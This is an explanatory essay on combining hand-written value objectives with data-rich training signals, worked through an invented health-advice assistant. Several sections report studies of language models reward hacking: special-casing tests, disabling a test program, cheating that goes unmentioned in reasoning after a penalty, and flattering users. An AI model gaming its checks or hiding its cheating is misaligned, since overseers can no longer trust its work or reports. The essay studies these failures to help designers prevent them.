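# Balancing a hand-written value objective against a training objective with abundant data

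## The two objectives and why neither is enough alone

An AI system learns when a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its score on some measure, called the objective. Designers who want the system to have good values can write the objective themselves, but applying it to an example takes skill and time, so they will have few examples to train on. They can also pick an objective that comes with millions of examples, such as users' ratings, but nobody has established how closely it follows good values. How to balance the two is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.

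### Basic terms

A *label* is a judgement or fact recorded for one example, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. A *loss* is a number that measures how poorly an output matches its label, and training lowers it. A common loss for forecasts is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For example, when a user likes an answer, a model that forecast a 90% chance of this has a loss of 0.11, and one that forecast 10% has a loss of 2.30. A *reward* is a score that training raises.

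The *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a chatbot, it assigns a probability $\pi(y)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a question. During training the policy may produce millions of answers, too many for people to grade, so developers fit a *reward model* to the human judgements they have and use it to score the answers. But as *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out, a reward model can be wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from, and the policy may exploit the mistakes. Developers can also have a language model score outputs against written instructions (an *LLM judge*), often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge scores separately.

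A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended one. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on an objective through behaviour its designers did not want. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further gains on a proxy lower the quality the designers care about. *Regret* is how much worse the obtained policy does on the intended objective than the best achievable policy.

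One common guard against both failures is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the system as it stood before this round of training. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities and $\beta$ sets the price. If the reference model gives some answer a probability of 1% and the new policy gives it 50%, with one alternative taking up the rest in each case, the sum comes to about 1.6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shift has to earn at least 0.16 in extra reward to pay for itself. The penalty limits how far the policy travels, but a short move in a bad direction costs no more than a short move in a good one.

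A *written objective* is a loss, reward, rule set or rubric that people write by hand because they believe satisfying it yields good values. A *data-rich objective* is a loss with abundant labelled data, such as predicting text, user ratings or clicks. Neither exactly captures the *intended values*, meaning what the designers want the system to care about or do. The nearest thing to a direct measurement of those values is a *trusted label*, a costly judgement of one output by someone competent to apply the intended standard.

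### A health-advice assistant

For example, a company might build an assistant to answer health questions. Its written standard requires the assistant to answer accurately, state how uncertain each answer is, and send people to care in an emergency. Clinicians have time to grade 100 answers against this standard, while users have left millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, cites a March poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. *ClinAlign* (2026) offers a much fuller version of the written standard, with health principles sorted by urgency, uncertainty, expertise and type of task. For instance, when only an examination or a test could settle a serious question, the assistant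 should say so, avoid a definite diagnosis and explain when to seek urgent evaluation.

A hundred grades are too few to train on alone. If the assistant makes some dangerous mistake once in every 200 answers, a random sample of 100 answers will miss it about 61% of the time. A policy trained hard on so few examples could also learn their quirks. The standard may also have gaps its writers never noticed.

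The ratings have the opposite problem. With millions of them, the company can estimate precisely what users like, but collecting more only improves that estimate. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Someone with a blood clot in the lung may also find a reassuring answer helpful when rating it. Tanatarova describes a similar case, in which a Florida man suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him.

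### Specified values and learned values

Researchers saw the need to combine the two sources before chatbots were in wide use. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, describes the intentions of a system's operators as fuzzy and sometimes contradictory. Mallah considers it implausible, if not impossible, to write them out in full in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. Learning values by watching people also has a weakness, because people are often irrational or ill-informed.

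In a single short paragraph, Mallah proposes a balance in which designers specify core values at the start and hold them rather firm. The system then learns further values and preferences in layers that are progressively easier to change, and checks each layer against the core. In the health example, "send emergencies to care" would be in the core, while tone and length could follow the ratings. The proposal anticipates several later methods, but it has no rule for how firm the core should be or for finding out that the core itself is wrong. Elsewhere the survey raises a related worry, that a long-lived system held strictly to its original values would eventually look very odd, as one built several hundred years ago would look now.

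To learn everything from people, without a hand-written core, a system would need a model of human beings with one part for beliefs and another for values. An early argument against relying on this approach is that making the model more realistic makes the values less clear. The simplest candidate is the perfectly rational agent of economics, whose values are clear because it always does what serves them best. But people buy lottery tickets and drive without seatbelts, and a model that allows no mistakes implies that they value these things for their own sake. A more realistic model allows for laziness, bias and poor foresight. Each allowance adds another way to explain the same behaviour, so the behaviour does less to determine the values.

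The standard remedy for models with too much freedom is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to favour some solutions over others. Here the penalty would have to favour models that describe people as people describe each other, using beliefs and desires. Such descriptions are fuzzy and messy, and the generic penalties engineers use, such as one on large internal numbers, come nowhere near capturing them. Somebody would have to write a far more complicated penalty or learn it from data. Learning it would raise the original question again, this time for the penalty, so a designer who hoped to avoid a written objective would still need one to interpret the data.

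### Why behaviour does not settle values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this worry into a mathematical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They model a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the reward function $R$ represents what the person wants and the planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, bias and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming the observer knows this policy perfectly in every situation, so further observation could not help.

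A person's policy alone does not reveal their reward function. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce $\pi$. Every reward function therefore fits the behaviour. An observer who acts on the person's behalf could also do badly. A result building on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever the observer does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

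A planner that ignores what a person wants looks like a cheat, and the usual defence against cheats of this kind is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, by applying $p$ to $R$, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Now consider three absurd pairs:

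- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the most immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the *least* immediate reward.

Each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, so all three are close to the minimum length. A preference for simplicity does not rule them out, and may well favour them.

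Another pair is more troubling because it is not obviously absurd. It reverses both halves of the true account $(p, R)$ to give $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives $p(R)$, the same behaviour. The reversed account is about as simple as the true one but has the opposite values.

The last part of their case is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any account people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They label this a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A true account of a person can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to derive that person's behaviour,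 since a brain with aims and failings does produce that behaviour. By the same reasoning, it seems physicists could not use simplicity to separate laws from starting conditions, because one can always write a "law" that merely lists everything that happened.

The objection is weaker against the reversed pair, which needs only a few more symbols than the true account, even if the true account is the simplest of all. Under the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight. Two extra bits would therefore leave the opposite values with a quarter of the weight of the true ones, a risk few people would accept in a system that gives medical advice.

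### One choice, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

Perhaps Alice wants to win money, calculates the odds from the cards and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, takes his confidence as a sign that he has the two tens and expects to lose. In this hand the two wishes are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead to the same call. An observer who watched her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards could tell which wish she had only by assuming that she acts sensibly when she has full information. That assumption about her planner is plausible,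 but it can't be derived from her behaviour.

The same thing happens with the health assistant. A user describes chest pain, sees one answer that calls it probable indigestion and another that advises urgent care, and gives the first a thumbs-up.

| What the user values | Reward for reassuring answer | Reward for urgent-care answer | How the user chooses | Rating that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
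| Comfort now | +1 | −1 | Correctly picks the comforting answer | Thumbs-up for reassurance |
| Staying alive | −1 | +1 | Wrongly believes the pain is harmless | Thumbs-up for reassurance |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Approves whichever answer comes first | Thumbs-up for reassurance |

An assistant that adopts the values in the top row will soothe people who are having heart attacks, while one that adopts the values in the middle row will send them to hospital. A million more ratings of the same kind would let a model predict the next rating very well, but they would not rule out any of the three readings. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when a designer treats the prediction as a description of what people want. It does not limit how well a model can predict behaviour.

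### Assumptions that escape the result

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value or what counts as sensible behaviour. No amount of observation can provide these assumptions. They hope that a small set will be enough and that data can fill in the rest. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake.

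The most widely used assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. In its standard form, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so if 73% of users prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer is worth about one unit more. This rules out the reversed pair, in which a person reliably picks the worse option. But it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference, which puts the user with chest pain in the top row of the table.

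It also doesn't fully determine the reward when choices have consequences over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial example in which the reward of every action is set to the logarithm of how often people take it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever people wanted. One remedy is to fix the reward of a single action in each situation beforehand. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, that leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ unknown rewards, as many as the free numbers in the observed behaviour. The analyst can then solve for the unknown rewards, but their accuracy depends on the values fixed at the start.

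A designer who knows what kinds of mistakes people make can include them in the model. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), found that modelling structured irrationality can make reward inference better than it would be from perfectly rational behaviour. A person who errs in a consistent pattern can reveal more about what they value than one who always picks the best option, but only if the designer knows the pattern.

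Experiments can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the outcomes. If a fixed bias makes the user perceive 90% of real successes and 40% of real failures as successes, an option that works half the time seems to work 65% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the option really does work 65% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The paper proves that no method that uses only the choices can tell these two cases apart better than guessing.

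They then let the observer interfere by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on that option. A user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against a settled belief, keeps choosing it, so a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two types with any desired reliability. The same test can miss a fixed bias. If the user never mistakes a failure for a success, biased and unbiased users see the same run of failures and respond alike. In any case, a health company cannot arrange for its advice to fail, but it could ask for a second rating after the user has seen a doctor, when fewer false beliefs would keep the rating from reflecting the user's interests.

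The clinicians' 100 grades avoid the problem in another way, because they don't infer values from what patients do. Each grade records a competent person's view of whether an answer was good or bad, so it can favour the middle row of the table over the top one. The grades also assume that the standard and the clinicians applying it are right, but people can state that assumption and argue about it. The written objective can therefore separate the two rows, which no number of ratings could do, but the ratings cover a range of questions and phrasings that 100 answers cannot.

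### A loss as a tool

The argument so far has treated an objective as a statement of values that can be correct or incorrect. Alex Turner objects to this framing in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He criticizes the plan of finding a loss that captures what designers want and then training a system to care about exactly that loss, which he considers both extremely hard and unnecessary. "Loss functions chisel circuits into networks," he writes, and a loss does not have to resemble the values it produces in the system.

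After each output, the training program computes a small change to the system's internal numbers that makes the computations behind a rewarded output more likely to recur, so the system need not ever come to pursue the reward itself. Turner gives the example of a trainer who teaches a dog to stand on its hind legs by first giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not value lifted paws, but uses the treat because of the behaviour it leads to later. Turner adds that a system that did care only about its score would be dangerous, since it would have strong reason to look for errors in the scoring.

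An experiment in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by Azarbal and colleagues, lends this view some support. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, and instructed it to pass the tests even by special-casing, which means writing code that fakes the expected result. The model did so 28% of the time. They then trained the model on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more often than it had before this training. Every final answer in the training data was honest, but half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training had evidently strengthened that line of thought along with the answers.

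The finding is limited to one programming task and a training set of 146 examples. Training on this data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made two models that already cheated often cheat less. Every model still cheated more than it did after ordinary training on the same solutions. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the answers without the reasoning, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that correct labels do not guarantee the behaviour they describe.

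The content of an objective still matters under Turner's argument. Training tends to remove behaviour that scores badly, so a designer has some reason to be confident if dangerous answers earn a high loss, and good reason to worry if they earn a thumbs-up. But a clinician may find nothing wrong with the company's written standard, and a policy trained on it may still hedge every sentence and send people with headaches to the emergency room. Text prediction doesn't specify what good medical advice is, yet it may give the assistant most of its medical knowledge. The company therefore has to judge both the standard and the ratings by how the trained assistant answers questions that weren't used in training.

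## Writing the value objective by hand and testing it

Before training its assistant, the health company can score a few example answers by hand to check whether its written standard ranks wrong answers above right ones. This can reveal many faults that would be expensive to discover through training. The check is worthwhile because even people trained in the subject often write faulty objectives for toy problems, and the faults tend to look sensible when written down.

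### Forms a written objective can take

A clinician can follow the instruction "send people to care in an emergency", but a training program requires a number. The company can turn the instruction into a number in several ways.

| Form | Health-advice version | How precisely people can score it | What it leaves to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | One point per correct claim, minus three per false one | Exactly, once someone has judged the claims | What counts as a claim, and whether it is correct |
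| Penalty | Minus five for a definite diagnosis without an examination | Exactly, if a program can detect the behaviour | Everything the penalty does not mention |
| Rule set | "If the user reports chest pain and breathlessness, tell them to call an ambulance" | Pass or fail in the listed cases | Unlisted cases and clashes between rules |
| Rubric | Ten yes-or-no criteria with weights | Fairly precisely, one criterion at a time | Borderline cases of each criterion |
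| Statement of principles | "Answer as a careful doctor would who respects the patient's choices" | Roughly, and readers may differ a lot | Almost all of the application |

A formula is often the most exact option for a simulated robot, because the simulator reports speed and position directly. A health answer comes with no such measurements, so someone has to decide whether each claim is correct before a score can be calculated. A penalty can be easy to check, but it covers so little that an assistant that never answered would score perfectly. A statement of principles applies even to cases its writers didn't foresee, but it gives less consistent results.

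Rules and principles also differ in when the judgement happens. The writer of a rule decides in advance, without seeing the case, while whoever applies a principle decides with the case in view. The company therefore learns what a principle means in practice only after it has been applied.

For the health standard, a rubric is a reasonable middle course. Two clinicians who disagree can see which criterion divides them, and the company can later give the same list to an LLM judge. But the company still has to combine the criteria into one score. If it uses a weighted sum, the rubric becomes a formula, and good marks for tone can make up for a missed heart attack. The company could instead give zero to any answer that misses an emergency, so that nothing can make up for the failure. But a nearly adequate answer that misses one would then score the same as a terrible one, and training couldn't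 use the score to tell them apart.

### How well people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's task is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step.

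Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. An easy correct answer gave one point for every step spent fed and nothing otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added hints, such as points for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. They found that 53% of participants had written a reward that failed in at least one layout. The share of rewards that worked fell from 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners.

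One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the creature does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, which earns it 0.3 on most steps, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. A trip to the food earns 1 point a step for about ten steps, until thirst returns. The creature then loses a point a step on the walk back, which can take nine steps, so the trip gains almost nothing. Like most participants, this one had graded each state separately, but training adds up rewards over time. A health rubric that gives a point for every sensible caution has the same flaw, because the answer with the most cautions scores highest.

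The study also found that participants fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had passed over an earlier attempt that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is loose, since a reward counted as overfitted if it did much worse with any one of the three, and the evidence comes from short sessions on one toy task. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards, all of which worked in easy layouts. How well a reward did with one algorithm was at most weakly correlated with how well it did with another (rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.25). A designer who tunes a reward until training goes well may therefore learn more about the training than about the reward.

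Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could estimate how the reward would score a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and how it would score a car that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but most of the other eight still gave the crash the higher score.

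In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also encouraged driving habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to reward outcomes and let the system work out how to achieve them.

People without expertise also tend to describe the means. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. The participants specified each behaviour both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward (a table of points for actions). They got 17.8% of the goals right and 46.7% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a step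 along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the video ended with the suitcase on the floor.

The apparent advantage of rewards disappeared in two follow-ups. In one, with five people, the videos highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the other, 15 people scored facts instead of actions and got 10 out of 15 right with both methods. Participants in the main study still preferred goals, which took them 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards.

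These scores can't be used to compare non-experts with the experts on the grid, because Rani and colleagues used tasks with no element of chance and each objective had to work in only one setting. Their other result is more useful for testing. When 15 different people saw a correct objective and chose which of three videos it would produce, they were right more than 90% of the time with either method. People may be better at recognising what an objective leads to than at writing one, at least when the tasks are small and they are given the possible results.

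The advice to reward outcomes needs some care when the objective concerns values. For example, "State how uncertain each answer is" describes conduct. The company could instead reward the outcome that users rely on an answer only as much as they should, but it can't easily observe that outcome, and honesty about uncertainty may matter even when nobody acts on it. A standard can properly include conduct that its writers value for its own sake. Problems arise when they give full reward to a habit they included only because it usually leads to something else.

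### How written objectives fail

An objective can omit something its writers care about. The omission typically shows up as a high score for behaviour that an outsider immediately finds wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs that use language models to write and revise robot rewards. In one case, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reward supplied with the task, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) attributes such surprises to rewards that designers write with certain situations in mind and then use in others. It suggests treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, which could make automatic repair possible.

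An objective can also contain all the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Knox and colleagues test for this with a gamble. Let $G$ be the total score of an outcome, and find the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If parking scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90, then $p$ is 0.9. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet it favours driving over parking even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. The two driving rewards that had passed the simpler comparison failed this one. Even the strictest of the nine would have favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

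A correct objective may give too little information to learn from. Suppose the health company gives 1 point to an answer that meets the whole standard and 0 to any other, and the untrained assistant succeeds once in 1,000 answers. About 94% of batches of 64 answers will then contain no success, and since every failure scores 0, training can't favor the better failures over the worse. A score that stays flat for a long time is a sign of this problem. Designers usually respond by adding points for partial progress, and many of the faulty driving rewards arose this way. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping these extra points separate from the real objective and using methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. One such method adds points for moving to a better situation and subtracts them for moving away again, so going round in circles earns nothing.

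Finally, a rule may penalize behavior that should be discouraged but be applied to the wrong target. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

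During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheats the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of cheats, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, while mentioned cheating fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. There is less evidence that it caused the extra cheating, which training on the task might have produced anyway.

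Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The fault shows when a second measure, which the penalty doesn't apply to, gets worse. The health company could make a similar mistake by penalizing the word "cancer" to discourage needless alarm. Its assistant might then leave the word out of answers to people who urgently need to hear it.

### Testing the health standard before training

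Suppose the company turns its standard into a first formula:

$$S = A + U + E$$

Here $A$ is the share of an answer's factual claims that are correct. $U$ is 1 if the answer states how uncertain it is and 0 otherwise. $E$ is 1 if the answer tells a user with an emergency to seek care and 0 otherwise.

A clinician ranks some example answers before seeing their scores, and the company then checks whether the formula ranks them the same way. For example, a user with chest pain might get one of two answers. The first gives correct facts about indigestion and expresses uncertainty but doesn't mention urgent care, so it scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The second tells the user to go to hospital, but half its facts are wrong and it expresses no uncertainty, so it scores 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The clinician prefers the second answer because it might save the user's life, but the formula scores the first higher.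 If $E$, the third term, counts three times, the scores become 2 and 3.5, which matches the clinician's ranking.

Ten answers to the same question make 45 pairs. If the formula and the clinician agree on the order of 41 pairs and disagree on 4, a common summary is $(41-4)/45$, or 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is complete reversal. The company should still read the four disagreements, since one about a heart attack matters more than three about wording. Another useful test is to correct a known defect in an answer and change nothing else. If the score falls, the formula is rewarding the defect.

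Some of the test questions should look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a flaw in a self-driving car's reward that was discovered when the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. In its simulations, choosing test scenes by how much they would reveal about the reward worked better than choosing them by apparent difficulty. For the assistant, a routine question about a painkiller may reveal more than one about a rare disease. The clinician's ranking can also be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences are not the person's real ones.

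The company next scores a degenerate policy, one that nobody would want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes such a test. Of 67 learned policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training had caused the strange behaviour, the researchers wrote two simple scripts, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, which indicates that the reward was at fault.

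Suppose the assistant is asked 100 questions, 10 of which are emergencies. A careful assistant gets 95% of its claims right, states its uncertainty in 90 answers, recognises nine of the emergencies and needlessly sends five other users to hospital. Under one degenerate policy, the assistant tells everybody, "I can't be sure what this is, so go to an emergency department." Under another, it tells them only, "I can't be sure what this is." Neither policy produces a false claim, so both get full marks for accuracy.

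| Policy | Average score with $E$ counted three times | After subtracting 1 per needless referral | After also adding 1 for giving the information asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 2.12 | 2.07 | 3.02 |
| Emergency department for everyone | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| "I can't be sure" for everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last column assumes that the careful assistant gives the information in 95 of its answers and the other two never do. Before the changes, sending everyone to hospital earns the highest possible score, because the standard neither penalized needless referrals nor rewarded giving the information.

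The clinicians still need to check the weights against a choice with uncertain outcomes. With 3 points for catching an emergency and 1 point lost for a needless referral, referral scores better on average only when the chance of an emergency is above 25%. If the clinicians would send someone to hospital at a 1% chance, catching an emergency has to be worth 99 points. At that weight, sending everyone to hospital scores 11.0, more than the 10.67 of an otherwise careful assistant that misses two of the ten emergencies. Clinicians who find this result absurd may not have meant the 1% figure, or they may have set the penalty for crowding emergency rooms too low. Either way, they have found an inconsistency in their standard before training begins.

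**It helps to have a second person apply the standard.** A formula can match one clinician's judgments perfectly and still depend on that clinician's own interpretation of the criteria. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. The health company can expect raters to agree more on "mentions urgent care" than on "explains the risk clearly".

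Suppose two clinicians separately grade 20 answers on one criterion. Both pass 16 answers and both fail one, while the first clinician alone passes two and the second alone passes one. They agree on 17 of 20, or 85%, which sounds good. But because both pass nearly everything, they would agree on 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85-0.78}{1-0.78} \approx 0.32$$

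A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At 0.32, the clinicians should discuss the three answers they disagreed on, rewrite the criterion and try it on new answers. With only 20 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the exercise can reveal a badly worded criterion but can't establish that a criterion is good. If the clinicians have time for 100 gradings, grading 20 answers twice also reduces the number of different answers they can grade from 100 to 80.

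Raters also need to see the evidence that the criterion depends on. In the robot study, human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at 0.36 for robots that assist patients, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show. A clinician who reads only the assistant's last answer may miss that the user mentioned a numb arm three messages earlier. Two clinicians from the same department may also agree because they overlook the same things, so the company would do better to choose a second rater who had no part in writing the standard and who sees different patients.

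## Choosing a data-rich objective and finding out what it measures

The company should test its user ratings before training on them, as it did with its written standard. The standard was at least written to describe a good answer, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that someone clicked it. The company also has other options, since four kinds of label are cheap enough to collect by the million.

| Source | What one label records | Why it tends to go with good advice | Where the two part |
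|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction and imitation | What somebody wrote next | Much medical writing is accurate and careful | A model also learns the writers' mistakes |
| Paired preferences | Which of two answers a person preferred | People can often recognise the better answer | People like to hear that they are right |
| Clicks and ratings | What a user did after seeing an answer | Users tend to return to what helps them | Worry and anger also hold attention |
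| Automatic checks | Whether an output passed a test | Correct answers pass | Some incorrect answers pass too |

### Text prediction and imitation

A language model first learns by predicting text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The label is the token that came next, so any published sentence supplies its own labels. A model has to learn some cardiology to predict how a cardiologist's case report ends.

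The loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not they are right. If 30% of the writers who discuss whether antibiotics cure colds say they do, the model with the lowest loss will give that answer 30% of the time. Training on more text only makes the model's estimate of that percentage more accurate.

Imitation narrows the text to examples worth copying, such as answers from experts or from a stronger model. The result then depends on who selects the examples and how. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, show how a sensible-looking selection can go wrong. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that tests the solution, and it can edit both. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or making the test approve everything. Because the arithmetic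 is easy to check, the researchers always know which it did.

They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated its way past the test when it couldn't find a solution, so the filter removed honest failures and kept the cheats. These made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples. Someone who read 100 of the examples at random would have had a 30% chance of seeing no cheating.

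Models that had imitated these examples still almost never cheated. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them further with a reward for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated when trained with this reward alone, now cheated on 80–90% of puzzles at their peak. Llama3.1-8B never started cheating under the same training. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target instead.

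### Preferences and flattery

Many developers show people two answers and record which one they prefer. They then fit a reward model that predicts these choices from a single score for each answer. The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people make random slips of the kind described in section 1.

People's preferences may not fit any set of scores with one score per answer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in that case, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those preferences on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which answers the company chose to pair.

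For example, suppose three equally large groups of users see a brief answer, a detailed one and a cautious one. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers detailed, then cautious, then brief, and the third prefers cautious, then brief, then detailed. Two thirds of users then prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to brief. If the data contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the reward model gives the three answers equal scores. If it contains eight times as many comparisons of brief with detailed as of each other pair, the brief answer gets the highest score. The reward model then predicts that 43% of users prefer the cautious answer to the brief one, although 67% do.

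People's preferences are a bigger problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on conflicts such as a quarrel with a friend. Some participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives. The AI's answers either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done.

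People who got the endorsement rated the answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back. They also became more convinced that they were right and were 10–28% less willing to make amends. Changing the style from machine-like to warm made no significant difference to these judgements, so adjusting the tone probably won't remove the harm. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read attempts at neutral answers as approval.

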